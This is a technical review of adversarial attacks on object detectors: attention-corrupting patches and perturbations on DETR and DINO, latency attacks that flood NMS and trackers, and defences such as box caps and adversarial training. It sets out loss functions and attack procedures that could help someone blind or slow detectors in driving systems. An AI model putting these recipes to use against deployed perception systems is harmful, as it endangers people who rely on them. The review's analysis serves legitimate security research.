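Attacks that optimize a loss on the detector's output make poor use of the attention weights. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, traced this to the softmax, because a weight close to 0 or 1 hardly responds to small changes in its raw score. In DETR's encoder layers, they found that the gradient through the attention weights was typically only 3% to 19% as large as the gradient through the values. An ordinary attack therefore works mainly by changing the values rather than the attention weights.

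Their attack, Attention-Fool, works on the raw scores instead. It places a small patch over one token, $i^*$, and raises the average score that all $n$ tokens give it:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_{j i^*}$$

If the patch reached a raw score of 8 in the shoulder token's row, the softmax would give it 99% of the weight and leave the face, torso, pavement and sky to share the other 1%. One patch can take most of the attention from many tokens at once because the queries in trained transformers tend to lie close together and far from the keys. Moving a single key towards the cluster of queries makes that key the best match for most of them.

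Lovisotto and colleagues put a 64 × 64 pixel patch, covering less than 0.64% of the picture, near the top-left corner of 100 COCO images and optimised it for 1,000 steps. They ignored boxes lying mostly on the patch, so the scores measure damage to the rest of the scene. The class loss pushes predictions towards "no object", and the attention loss acts only on the first encoder layer. "High-res" models keep twice the feature resolution. The figures are mAP in per cent, averaged over IoU thresholds.

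| DETR backbone | Clean | Class loss | Attention loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, high-res | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, high-res | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

With this patch size, attacking attention alone worked slightly better than attacking the class scores on the two ResNet-50 models and much better on the two ResNet-101 models. With a 48-pixel patch, the advantage disappeared on the ResNet-50 models but remained on the ResNet-101 models. Nobody has explained why the backbones differ. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that unusually large values leaving the backbone make the first encoder layer fragile.

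Deformable attention defeats this kind of patch, because the tokens do not compare themselves with its key and most of them never read from its location. Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, confirmed this on Deformable DETR, where an attention patch in the style of Attention-Fool had little effect even at the largest size they tried. They attacked the offsets instead. Their pointer loss is the squared distance between the points that the tokens read from and a target location, and a second loss raises the weights of those points. They built four attacks from these parts:

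- In the inward attack, a patch pulls the reading points towards the target.
- In the outward attack, it pushes them away from the target.
- The standalone patch pulls the points to itself and also raises the detector's training loss.
- The collaborative attack splits that work, so that one patch redirects the points to a second, which carries the pattern that spoils the detections.

The last two attacks reduced average precision to 0% with patches covering less than 0.4% of the image. The inward and outward attacks used no output loss and needed larger patches. The outward attack is notable because it works without directing the tokens' attention to a common location. The test used only 40 images and full access to the model. It included no patch trained on the detector's loss alone, so it doesn't show how much the pointers contributed to the two strongest attacks.

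Alam and colleagues then attacked a system that combines seven cameras, in which tokens from one view can attend to tokens from all the others. Patches in only some of the views damaged detection across the whole system, and patches covering 0.1% of the total area reduced its accuracy score to 0%.

Making all these patches requires access to the target model's internals. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) aims for a patch that transfers to other models. It makes the patch on DETR and tests it on five other transformer detectors, including Deformable DETR and DINO. The patch is placed on a person, and the first loss raises attention only between the patch and the tokens inside that person's box, which resemble one another more than they resemble the background. In the decoder, the output of each cross-attention step combines information from the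 image with what the object query already held. The second loss reduces the query's share so that the patch has more influence. The third loss raises the background score.

On the Inria pedestrian images, a patch trained with only the background loss cut average precision at IoU 0.5 by about 30%, and the full attack added 28 percentage points to that reduction. On COCO images of people, the background loss alone produced a 23% cut, and the full attack added only 10 points. The patches were trained on Inria images, so part of the larger gain there may not carry over to new scenes. In an ablation, the encoder loss helped the attack more than the decoder loss did. The paper also reports missed detections in phone videos of a tablet displaying the patch, though the results depended considerably on lighting and viewing angle.

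### A direct attack on encoder attention

Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, drop both the patch and the output loss. They spread a faint perturbation $\delta$ over the whole image and choose it so that the encoder's raw attention scores approach a corrupted target $z^\star$:

$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\underset{h,\,t,\,s}{\text{mean}}\left[z^{h}_{ts}(x+\delta)-z^{\star h}_{ts}\right]^2$$

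No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The mean covers every attention head $h$, every token $t$ in the set $\mathcal{O}$ of tokens on objects, and all $S$ tokens $s$ that each of these attends to. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the detector once on the clean image and takes as $\mathcal{O}$ every token inside a box with a score above 0.5.
2. It records the raw scores of those tokens in the last encoder layer and computes the corrupted targets from them. The targets then stay fixed.
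3. It takes ten projected gradient steps of 2/255 each, within a budget of 8/255.

The detector's output serves only to locate the objects, and the loss contains no class scores or boxes. The formula is the same for deformable attention, except that the $K$ sampling points replace the $S$ tokens.

The attack has four alternative targets. Dispersion sets every raw score to zero, which spreads attention evenly. Re-ranking subtracts each score from the highest one, so the most important token becomes the least important. Permutation shuffles the scores at random. Peak suppression gives the highest score to the token that had the lowest, and the lowest score to all the others. The table shows each target applied to the shoulder token's scores of 3, 1, 0 and −1. The last two columns give the measured mAP in per cent on the 5,000 COCO validation images, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to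 0.95. DINO-Swin-L is DINO with a large Swin transformer as its backbone.

| Target | Face | Torso | Pavement | Sky | DETR-R50 | DINO-Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 42.1 | 56.8 |
| Dispersion | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Permutation (one example) | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 2.58 | 9.22 |
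| Peak suppression | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 2.48 | 1.59 |

Random noise of the same size left DETR-R50 at 39.9% and DINO-Swin-L at 56.2%. AFOG, with the same budget and number of steps, left them at 4.1% and 7.3%. On DETR-R50, the attacks on all four targets were stronger than AFOG, and the dispersion attack was stronger even with a quarter of the budget or half the steps. The choice of target matters much more on DINO-Swin-L, where the permutation attack was weaker than AFOG.

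Attacking the raw attention scores again worked better than attacking the weights after the softmax. When Jayasundara and colleagues targeted those weights instead, DETR-R50 kept 7.96% under dispersion, up from 0.97%, and 7.45% under re-ranking, up from 1.28%. Both post-softmax versions are weaker than AFOG, so the attack's lead over AFOG depends on targeting the raw scores.

A test on eight detectors used dispersion on all of them. The table includes AFOG-V because Yahn and colleagues had tested it on the same models, although *Corrupting Attention* compares its results only with the basic AFOG. The last six rows are DINO models with different backbones.

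| Detector | Clean | AFOG | AFOG-V | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

Dispersion beats AFOG on seven of the eight models and loses very slightly on ConvNeXt. Against AFOG-V, it wins only on the two original DETR models and loses on every DINO model. Re-ranking and peak suppression beat AFOG-V on DINO-Swin-L (1.44% and 1.59% against 2.4%), the only DINO model on which *Corrupting Attention* reports them. The evidence that attention is a better target than the output is therefore strong for global attention, but for deformable attention it comes from one detector and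 depends on choosing the right target within attention.

The paper's wider comparison with eleven earlier attacks deserves less weight. Its figures come from the AFOG paper, which took some of them from other papers, and the perturbation budgets range from 8/255 to about 20/255. The 21.0% listed for Attention-Fool on DETR-R50 was measured with a visible corner patch, on 100 images where the clean score was 53.0%. Several of the other attacks were crafted on a surrogate model, while the paper's own attack needs white-box access to the encoder.

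### Attention or features

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude from the success of attacks on all four targets that the weakness lies in the attention itself. But the perturbation enters through the pixels and passes through the backbone, so it can change the attention scores only by changing the features they depend on. The four attacks might all ruin the detections by distorting those features, regardless of their effect on the attention.

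The test of individual encoder layers bears on this. Targeting one layer of DETR-R50 at a time with dispersion gave these results, in per cent:

| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.60 | 4.61 | 7.36 | 3.36 | 2.57 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

The encoder's last layer is the best target, which the paper attributes to that layer feeding the decoder directly. That doesn't explain why the first layer, the furthest from the decoder, is a better target than the second or third. The first layer's raw attention scores depend only on the backbone's features and the position codes, so attacking them is close to attacking the features. The first-layer attack still left DETR with lower accuracy than AFOG did.

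Dispersion also requires the attack to push the raw scores to zero, not just even out the attention weights. Four raw scores of 5 would produce the same even weights as four zeros, but the loss would count each 5 as an error. The attack may therefore distort the queries and keys more than is needed to spread the attention.

The transfer results support the same conclusion. Perturbations made on DETR-R50 lowered DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone from 49.2% to 12.19%, compared with 17.81% for AFOG. Perturbations made on DINO lowered DETR-R50 to 12.35%, compared with 13.20% for AFOG. The paper presents this as transfer between two kinds of attention, but DINO computes its attention weights differently, so there is no obvious reason why a pattern designed to even out DETR's weights should disturb DINO's. The two detectors do share a backbone design, which was enough for a perturbation to transfer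 from Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet.

Another reason for doubt is that a DETR that Carion and colleagues trained without encoder layers still reached 36.7%, compared with 40.6% for the usual six layers. Removing the encoder's attention therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 points when the decoder is trained without it. A decoder trained on properly mixed tokens will lose more, but nobody knows how much more. Researchers could find out by running the detector on a clean image with the corrupted attention weights, and then on the attacked image with the clean weights.

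The corner patches are better evidence that attention itself is a weak point. On the ResNet-101 model, a patch reduced mAP from 54.4% to 2.1%. Lovisotto and colleagues traced the effect to a single token out of at least 625, and inside the encoder one token can affect the others only through attention.

### Detectors that take text prompts

Some newer detectors look for whatever a user describes in words. Grounding DINO, the main target in *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), adds to the DINO design a text encoder that turns the prompt into tokens and further attention layers that mix these with the image tokens. It also uses the text to select its object queries, whereas DETR has a fixed set. Its class scores measure how well each predicted object matches the words of the prompt.

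Each of these parts is a possible target, and a perturbation that broke the match between image and text could hide an object without changing its box. The 2025 attack instead plants a backdoor in advance by tuning the detector's prompts, so its success does not show which part would fail if only the pixels were changed.

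## Duplicate removal and the stages after it

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) is a fixed procedure with no learned weights, so an attacker can influence it only through the boxes and scores it receives. Some attacks try to make NMS keep boxes it should delete, which fills the output with false detections. Others try to slow NMS so much that the detector's output arrives too late. Nguyen and colleagues classify slowdowns as attacks on availability, separate from vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks.

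### How the cost of NMS grows

Only candidates whose detection scores pass the threshold enter NMS. Each time NMS keeps a box, it computes that box's IoU with every lower-scoring box still on the list to find duplicates.

In the worst case, no box overlaps another enough for NMS to delete it. The first of $n$ boxes then needs $n-1$ comparisons, the next needs $n-2$, and so on:

$$(n-1)+(n-2)+\dots+1=\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

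Duplicate removal takes one comparison for boxes A and C in the street photograph, up to 4,950 for 100 boxes, and up to 50 million for 10,000 boxes. Doubling the number of boxes roughly quadruples the maximum number of comparisons.

A simple program avoids much of this work when the boxes overlap. If only 500 of 20,000 candidates survive, it makes at most 10 million comparisons instead of 200 million. Common software for graphics processors (GPUs) gives up that saving, because it computes the IoU of all pairs before it decides which boxes to delete. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, therefore approximate the time NMS takes as

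$$T \approx s\,(n^2 + mn)$$

where $n$ candidates enter, $m$ boxes survive and $s$ depends on the hardware and the boxes. Since $m$ cannot exceed $n$, a larger number of survivors can at most double the time. In their tests with artificial boxes, adding candidates raised the time by up to 20 times. With few candidates, fixed overheads dominate and the time hardly changes.

### Daedalus: boxes too small to overlap

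*Daedalus*, which Derui Wang and colleagues published in 2019, describes an attack meant to reduce a detector's accuracy. The attack raises the scores of many candidates above the threshold and shrinks their boxes so that few overlap enough for NMS to delete them.

Two square boxes 100 pixels wide with centres 10 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.82, so NMS deletes the one with the lower score. If the attack shrinks both to 20 pixels wide without moving their centres, the IoU falls to 0.33, which is below the usual YOLO limit of 0.45, and NMS keeps both. At 10 pixels wide, the boxes no longer overlap. The shrinking also spoils real detections, because a box a tenth as wide as a person no longer fits the person.

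The detector then outputs many small false boxes. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Daedalus produces about 1,500 boxes and leaves mAP at IoU 0.5 below 0.001. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports less damage, with the attack lowering the score of YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5, from 73.3% to 12.8% on PASCAL VOC.

A loss that reduces the overlap between boxes takes a lot of computation because it needs a gradient for every pair. Daedalus reduces the computation by tracking only some of the boxes, but Chen's team still needed about 145 minutes to make ten altered images with it.

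### Phantom Sponges, Overload and Groundswell

Phantom Sponges, which Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues published in 2023, aims to increase processing time instead. It uses one universal pattern to create thousands of false candidates, called phantoms. Like Daedalus, it shrinks the boxes to reduce their overlap. A separate loss term is meant to preserve the original detections, since a detector that suddenly misses every car is easy to notice. Giving this term more weight preserves more detections but leaves room for fewer phantoms.

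Overload drops the terms for overlap and box size and only raises scores. Chen's team argue that the overlap term adds little delay because NMS on a GPU compares all pairs of boxes anyway. Their attack divides the image into a grid and reduces the changes in cells that already hold many boxes, so the perturbation acts mainly where there is room for more phantom boxes. Unlike Phantom Sponges, it computes a new perturbation for each image.

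Xia, Gao and Shi, in *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, present a universal attack called Groundswell. They preserve the original detections by leaving part of the image unchanged. In the driving photographs they used, the middle 30% of the picture contained over 71% of the objects, so they altered only a band at the top and another at the bottom. During training, the attack adjusts the width of these bands to match the share of objects that the attacker wants to protect. It minimises

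$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big[\max\left(0,\;\tau-C_i\,p_{i,k}\right)+\lambda\,w_i h_i\Big]$$

Here $C_i$ is the objectness of candidate $i$, $p_{i,k}$ is its score for the chosen class $k$, and $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height. The first part of the loss reaches zero once the detection score passes the threshold $\tau$, which was 0.25 in the experiments. Box B on the empty pavement has a person score of 0.6, so an objectness of 0.42 is enough to send it to NMS. Raising its detection score further would not slow NMS down any more, nor would it lower this part of the loss.

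Xia and colleagues compared the attacks on YOLOv5s using a desktop GPU. "Detections kept" is the share of the original detections that the detector still reports.

| Attack | Candidates entering NMS | NMS time | Total time | Detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| Phantom Sponges, no preservation | 18,900 | 26.2 ms | 39.8 ms | 18% |
| Phantom Sponges, strongest preservation | 13,300 | 12.8 ms | 24.9 ms | 63% |
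| Overload | 15,400 | 19.1 ms | 31.0 ms | 5% |
| Groundswell, no preservation | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18% |
| Groundswell, strongest preservation | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64% |

Increasing the candidates from 101 to 19,000 raises the number of possible pairs from about 5,000 to about 180 million, a factor of 36,000. NMS took only 18 times as long, because a GPU makes many comparisons at once and most of the original 1.7 ms was probably overhead. The total time rose by a factor of 2.7.

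Groundswell and Phantom Sponges give almost the same results at comparable settings. Groundswell's advantage is that it takes about 80% less training time and half the computing resources to prepare. Both attacks face a trade-off between slowing the detector and preserving its detections. Xia and colleagues cite a limit of 30 ms for highly automated driving, and neither attack reached it in the settings that preserved over 60% of the detections.

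The slowdown is greater on slower hardware. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, Chen's team found that Overload raised the median processing time of YOLOv5s from 16.4 to 217.8 ms per image. For more than 90% of the attacked images, the detector passed over 20,000 candidates to NMS, close to its maximum of 25,200. The Jetson's speed fell from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second when every image in a continuous stream was attacked, and to 12.3 when only a quarter were. The A100, a data-centre GPU, slowed by a factor of about three.

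The same team tested the effect of overlap by changing the IoU limit on the Jetson. At the usual limit of 0.45, the median image took 218 ms and about 2,250 boxes survived. Letting every box survive raised the median time only to 245 ms, and a limit of 0, which left about 550 boxes, lowered it only to 200 ms. Small boxes therefore contribute little to a slowdown on a GPU, although they are essential for Daedalus, whose false detections must survive NMS.

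### Scores and box sizes are still the targets

These attacks all work by changing objectness, class scores and box size, not the NMS procedure itself. A slowdown attack largely fabricates objects, as TOG does, but in huge numbers.

Wang and colleagues tested this connection on YOLOv5. They made one perturbation with Overload's loss and another with the objectness part of the detector's training loss, then compared the resulting outputs. The cosine similarity was mostly between 0.875 and 0.95. It was only between 0 and 0.2 when they replaced the objectness part with the classification part. On this detector, Overload is therefore close to an ordinary attack on objectness.

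On YOLOv8, the attacker has to raise the class scores instead. YOLOv8 also produces only a third as many candidates as YOLOv5, which cuts the maximum number of comparisons to a ninth. Groundswell sent 6,400 candidates to NMS in YOLOv8s and raised the total time from 12.8 to 18.2 ms.

The class and the background affect how many phantoms an attacker can create. Wang's team found it much easier to make a detector report false cars on a racing track than false boats, and the reverse on a beach. On a plain black image, the two classes were equally easy to fake.

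### Do the slowdowns matter in practice?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, conclude that these attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form. They built an evaluation framework called EVADE and used it to test Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and a later refinement of Phantom Sponges across 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms and three collections of photographs.

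The attacks did not transfer to other YOLO versions, or even to other sizes of the same version, so an attacker has to know exactly which model the target runs. The universal patterns failed on new collections of photographs, even when the original and new collections both came from driving. Converting a model to another file format did not stop the attacks, and Overload still worked after a model's weights were converted to 8-bit integers.

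The evidence on hardware is less direct because Monteuuis's team did not time every attack on every platform, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The team timed NMS with artificial boxes and calculated how many candidates an attack would need to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 ms. When NMS ran on a GPU, no attack could produce enough candidates. When it ran on a CPU, YOLOv5 could take up to two seconds, while YOLOv8 stayed under half a second because it produced fewer candidates.

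This is hard to reconcile with the 218 ms that Chen's team measured on the Jetson NX, unless the hardware or the NMS software differed. Part of the disagreement is about how much delay is acceptable. In Wang's tests, attacks slowed a newer Jetson, the Orin NX, to 13 frames per second, or about 77 ms per frame. This is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 frames per second but well within a limit of 100 ms. The failure to transfer is a stronger objection because it applies whatever the limit.

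### Limiting the number of boxes

How well a cap on the number of boxes works as a defence depends on where it applies. The Ultralytics software has one cap before NMS and another after it. The first is 30,000 candidates, more than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce at the usual image size, so it never takes effect at that size. The second limits the final detections to 300 by default.

Monteuuis's team lowered that second cap to 10. Under the four attacks, the number of reported boxes fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 reported on clean images. Gu and colleagues point out that this does not show NMS ran any faster. The software finishes all the comparisons before it discards the surplus boxes, so the cap protects only the stages after NMS. A limit of 10 would also discard correct detections of people and cars in a crowded street.

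Capping the number of candidates at 1,000 before NMS limits it to about 500,000 comparisons. However, high-scoring phantoms can fill the list and push out real objects, which turns a slowdown into a vanishing attack. Stopping NMS after a fixed time can also cause missed objects, because the software may skip the remaining images in a batch.

Cleaning the image before detection avoids this choice. PDM-Pure, a program that removes adversarial patterns, brought the box count on a small YOLOv8 model back to the clean level for all four attacks. JPEG compression did nearly as well there, leaving 55 boxes under Overload, but it left 64 under Daedalus on a YOLOv12 model. These tests measured box counts but not time, and none included a perturbation designed to survive the cleaning.

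### Training the detector to ignore phantoms

Wang and colleagues instead trained the detector to stop producing phantoms. Their method, Underload, is a form of adversarial training, in which the detector learns from attacked images with correct labels. It builds on their observation that phantoms appear in the background before they appear on real objects. The attack raises the objectness loss while a mask protects the objects, so the detector learns to resist changes to the background without training on heavily distorted objects.

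To account for hardware, the team also estimated how many candidates a given GPU can process in the time left after the network has run, and continued training until the attacked detector stayed below that number. The comparisons take up most of the extra time on small devices, but moving data between the GPU and the main processor takes up more of it on desktop GPUs. This helps explain why even an A100 exceeded 33 ms per frame in the team's tests.

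Underload restored the Jetson Orin NX from 13 frames per second to 43. The cost in accuracy varied a great deal. These are the results for YOLOv5s, as mAP in per cent at IoU 0.5:

| Images | Clean, normal training | Clean, Underload | Under Overload, normal training | Under Overload, Underload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 73.3 | 68.9 | 4.5 | 53.3 |
| COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| Berkeley DeepDrive (driving) | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |

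The paper highlights that the defended detector lost only 4.4 points on PASCAL VOC. On the driving photographs, where a delay would matter most, it lost almost a third of its accuracy on clean images. That is a large loss to accept for protection against an attack that may never happen. Two earlier forms of adversarial training reduced accuracy slightly more on these photographs and gave slightly less protection against Overload.

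### Slowing the tracker

In a car, the detections go on to a tracker, which compares every track with every detection in each frame. The computation needed to find the best overall matching can grow with the cube of the number of tracks or detections, whichever is larger. A slowdown attack fills the tracker with false tracks, whereas tracker hijacking corrupts the position of one track.

*SlowTrack*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, attacks detection and tracking together. It makes false detections appear and disappear in different parts of the image. The tracker keeps lost tracks for a while, so false tracks accumulate even if the detector reports only a limited number of boxes per frame. With 300 detections in every frame and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker could hold up to 9,000 tracks.

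Gu's survey gives results for this attack on a Jetson AGX Orin with ByteTrack, a widely used tracker. The average number of tracks rose from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking time rose from 3.3 to 139.9 ms. The attack was easy to notice because the tracker's accuracy score fell from 57 to 1.

In *SlowPerception*, the same group (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea physically by projecting patterns onto surfaces in front of the camera, and they report an average delay of 2.5 seconds. They targeted the tracker because a projector can create fewer phantoms than a digital attack, and because a cap on detections limits each frame but not the accumulated tracks. They also note that the printed patterns in Daedalus caused no delay, though that attack mainly targeted accuracy.

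### Detectors without NMS

Some detectors do not use NMS, so an attack cannot slow them at that step. They include DETR and its relatives, as well as YOLOv10 and YOLO26, whose heads output one box per object. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attack can still slow the tracker that runs after such a detector.

TrackFlood's loss raises the number of boxes above the detection threshold and spreads them across the image. Spreading them creates more tracks, because several false boxes in the same place may become a single track. For RT-DETR, which has only 300 predictions per image, the attack instead pushes every prediction's score towards a target above the threshold. The team trained one universal pattern for each detector and perturbation limit, then tested it on 593 new frames from KITTI, a collection of driving videos.

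The detector's own running time stayed within 1% of normal in every test, because the detector computes the same number of predictions whatever the image contains. The table shows how many times longer detection and tracking took together on a Jetson AGX Orin. A frame missed its deadline if it took more than 33 ms. The tracker OC-SORT spends more of its time on matching than ByteTrack does.

| Detector | Tracker | Slowdown at 8/255 | Slowdown at 32/255 | Missed deadlines at 32/255 |
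|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | ByteTrack | 1.47 | 6.90 | 62% |
| YOLOv10-n | OC-SORT | 2.11 | 13.54 | 100% |
| YOLO26-n | ByteTrack | 1.18 | 3.10 | 0% |
| YOLO26-n | OC-SORT | 1.37 | 5.09 | 72% |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09 | 1.90 | 26% |
| RT-DETR-l | OC-SORT | 1.11 | 2.19 | 78% |

At the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, none of these combinations missed a deadline. The serious failures appeared only at 32/255, where the perturbation is much easier to see. The slowdown factor alone is a poor guide to whether a detector will miss deadlines. With ByteTrack at 32/255, YOLO26-n slowed by a factor of 3.10 and met every deadline, while RT-DETR-l slowed by a factor of only 1.90 and missed a quarter of them, because RT-DETR-l normally takes much longer per frame.

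The attack on tracking needs only a few hundred false objects, far fewer than flooding NMS takes, because tracking runs on the CPU and does more work per box. On YOLOv10-n, with a perturbation limit of 32/255, the attack raised the average number of detections per frame from about 6 to 238, whereas Groundswell needed thousands to flood NMS.

These times apply only if the tracker starts after the detector has finished. Many systems run the two in parallel on successive frames. Slowing the tracker would then reduce the frame rate only once the tracker became slower than the detector. YOLO26 users who choose the head with NMS also reintroduce NMS, the older target.

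### Limiting what the tracker receives

The TrackFlood team tested a cap between the detector and the tracker, which passes on only the most confident detections. They used ByteTrack and the 8/255 attack:

| Detector | Detections passed on per frame | Slowdown under attack | Share of clean detections kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-l | No limit | 1.08 | 100% |
| RT-DETR-l | At most 20 | 1.06 | 70% |
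| RT-DETR-l | At most 10 | 1.01 | 42% |
| YOLO26-n | No limit | 1.17 | 100% |
| YOLO26-n | At most 10 | 1.10 | 95% |
| YOLO26-n | At most 5 | 1.03 | 67% |

For RT-DETR-l, the strictest limit discards more than half of the normal detections to remove an 8% slowdown that had not caused any missed deadlines. A limit might be worth the lost detections against the 32/255 attack, but Gu and colleagues did not test it there. They also counted only how many detections the limit let through. An attacker who knew the limit could give phantoms higher scores than the real objects, and the tracker would then run on time but track the wrong objects.

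The cap also does not stop tracks from accumulating over many frames. TrackShield, a defence inside the tracker, limits how many tracks and detections enter each matching step and removes tracks that look false. Gu and colleagues report in their survey that it cut the tracking time under SlowTrack from 139.9 to 6.3 ms, and that the limits alone cut it to 12.6 ms. Its cautious setting lowered the tracker's accuracy score on clean video by about one point, but its most aggressive setting lowered the score from 57 to 15.

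## Attacks on different components compared under the same conditions

Attacks on class scores, objectness scores, region proposals and attention weights have brought detectors close to zero accuracy. These attacks mostly used different detectors, images and attack budgets, so their results don't show which component is weakest. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues provides results that look more comparable, in a table of 23 attacks sorted by component and a test of several attacks under the same limits.

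### What a count of attacks measures

Most attacks in the table appear under more than one component:

| Component | Attacks that target it |
|---|---|
| Class confidence | 20 |
| Box position and size | 10 |
| Objectness | 7 |
| Context | 4 |
| Region proposals | 3 |
| Features | 2 |
| NMS | 2 |
| Consistency checks by a defence | 2 |
| Relevance map | 1 |

Only R-AP, RAD and TransPatch, which uses a transformer to generate patches, do not target class confidence.

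The table lists 20 published attacks on class scores and two on NMS. These counts reflect what researchers chose to attack, and class scores were the easiest place to start. The table also leaves out failed attempts, so the counts do not measure how safe each component is.

Fifteen of the 23 attacks appear in several rows. R-AP has a single loss but counts three times, because it attacks the region proposal network, whose outputs are objectness scores and box offsets. Daedalus can affect NMS only by changing the scores and sizes of the boxes, so it counts under all three. TOG counts three times because the table combines its versions, which range from one that raises the whole training loss (the "full loss") to the vanishing attack on objectness.

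Of the eight attacks with a single target, six target class confidence, one targets objectness and one targets the relevance map. No attack in the table targets box shape, region proposals or NMS alone, so even complete results for all 23 attacks would not isolate the effect of attacking each component.

### Five attacks with the same limits

Nguyen and colleagues then tested five attacks with public code on the 5,000 COCO validation images: TOG, DPatch, CAT, DPAttack (a patch attack on the objects themselves) and EBAD, which combines several surrogate models. They allowed each attack at most ten steps and a change of at most 10/255 per pixel, except that the two patch attacks had no per-pixel limit. The targets were Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone and YOLOv3 with Darknet-53, both with pretrained weights from the open-source toolbox MMDetection.

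The survey gives each result as a percentage drop in mAP, apparently at an IoU limit of 0.5. Three of the printed ten-step drops disagree with the mAP scores beside them. For fabrication on Faster R-CNN, the scores fall from 58.1% to 45.0%, a drop of 22.5%, but the printed figure is 14.77%, which is the result of using YOLOv3's clean score by mistake. On YOLOv3, the drop for full-loss TOG should be 58.9% instead of 60.22%, and the drop for DPAttack 14.8% instead of 22.68%. These are the drops in per cent, recomputed from the scores:

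| Attack | Faster R-CNN, 1 step | Faster R-CNN, 10 steps | YOLOv3, 1 step | YOLOv3, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, full loss | 16.9 | 55.6 | 14.8 | 58.9 |
| TOG, vanishing | 22.9 | 30.8 | 24.4 | 39.2 |
| TOG, fabrication | 11.5 | 22.5 | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| EBAD, one surrogate | 24.3 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 22.0 |
| EBAD, two surrogates | 23.6 | 22.5 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| DPAttack | 19.4 | 20.0 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
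| CAT | 6.4 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| DPatch | 4.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

After ten steps, attacking the full loss does the most damage to both detectors, but after one step the vanishing attack does more. On YOLOv3, objectness alone therefore looks like a better target than all the components together after one step, but a worse one after ten.

Comparing attacks by mAP also favours the full-loss attack, because it raises errors in class, objectness and position at once, and all three kinds of error lower mAP. By contrast, mAP can stay high when a vanishing attack pushes boxes below the threshold, and a fabricated box lowers mAP only if it ranks above real ones.

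The cap of ten steps also doesn't give every attack the same chance. DPatch's original version used up to 200,000 steps, so its result here is weak evidence about patches. The survey counts a step each time an attack queries the target, and EBAD can calculate several gradients between queries. On Faster R-CNN, one step took 5.1 seconds for EBAD and 0.8 seconds for TOG.

### Why TOG did better in its own tests

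The survey's results for TOG are far weaker than those reported by TOG's creators. All three tests in this table used ten steps and COCO images on YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone. The figures are mAP in per cent.

| Test | Budget | Clean | Full loss | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues, first paper | 8/255 | 54.89 | n/a | 0.51 | 5.89 |
| Chow and colleagues, second paper | 8/255 | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 |
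| Nguyen and colleagues | 10/255 | 52.80 | 21.70 | 32.10 | 38.30 |

The survey's larger budget should have made the attacks stronger. The ranking also differed: vanishing did the most damage and the full loss the least in the second paper, but the full loss did the most in the survey. The two results therefore support opposite conclusions about whether objectness is YOLOv3's weak point.

The IoU threshold does not explain the gap, because all three tests must have used 0.5: YOLOv3 scores only about 33% on COCO when the result is averaged over thresholds. If the survey kept more low-scoring boxes in its calculation, that could explain some of the weak vanishing result, but hardly the whole pattern.

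The pretrained weights may be a cause, but they are probably not the main one. The EBAD paper took its YOLOv3 from the same toolbox. With full access and the same pixel limit, its attacks gave the chosen object the chosen false label in 86% to 99% of cases, though they may have used more gradient steps.

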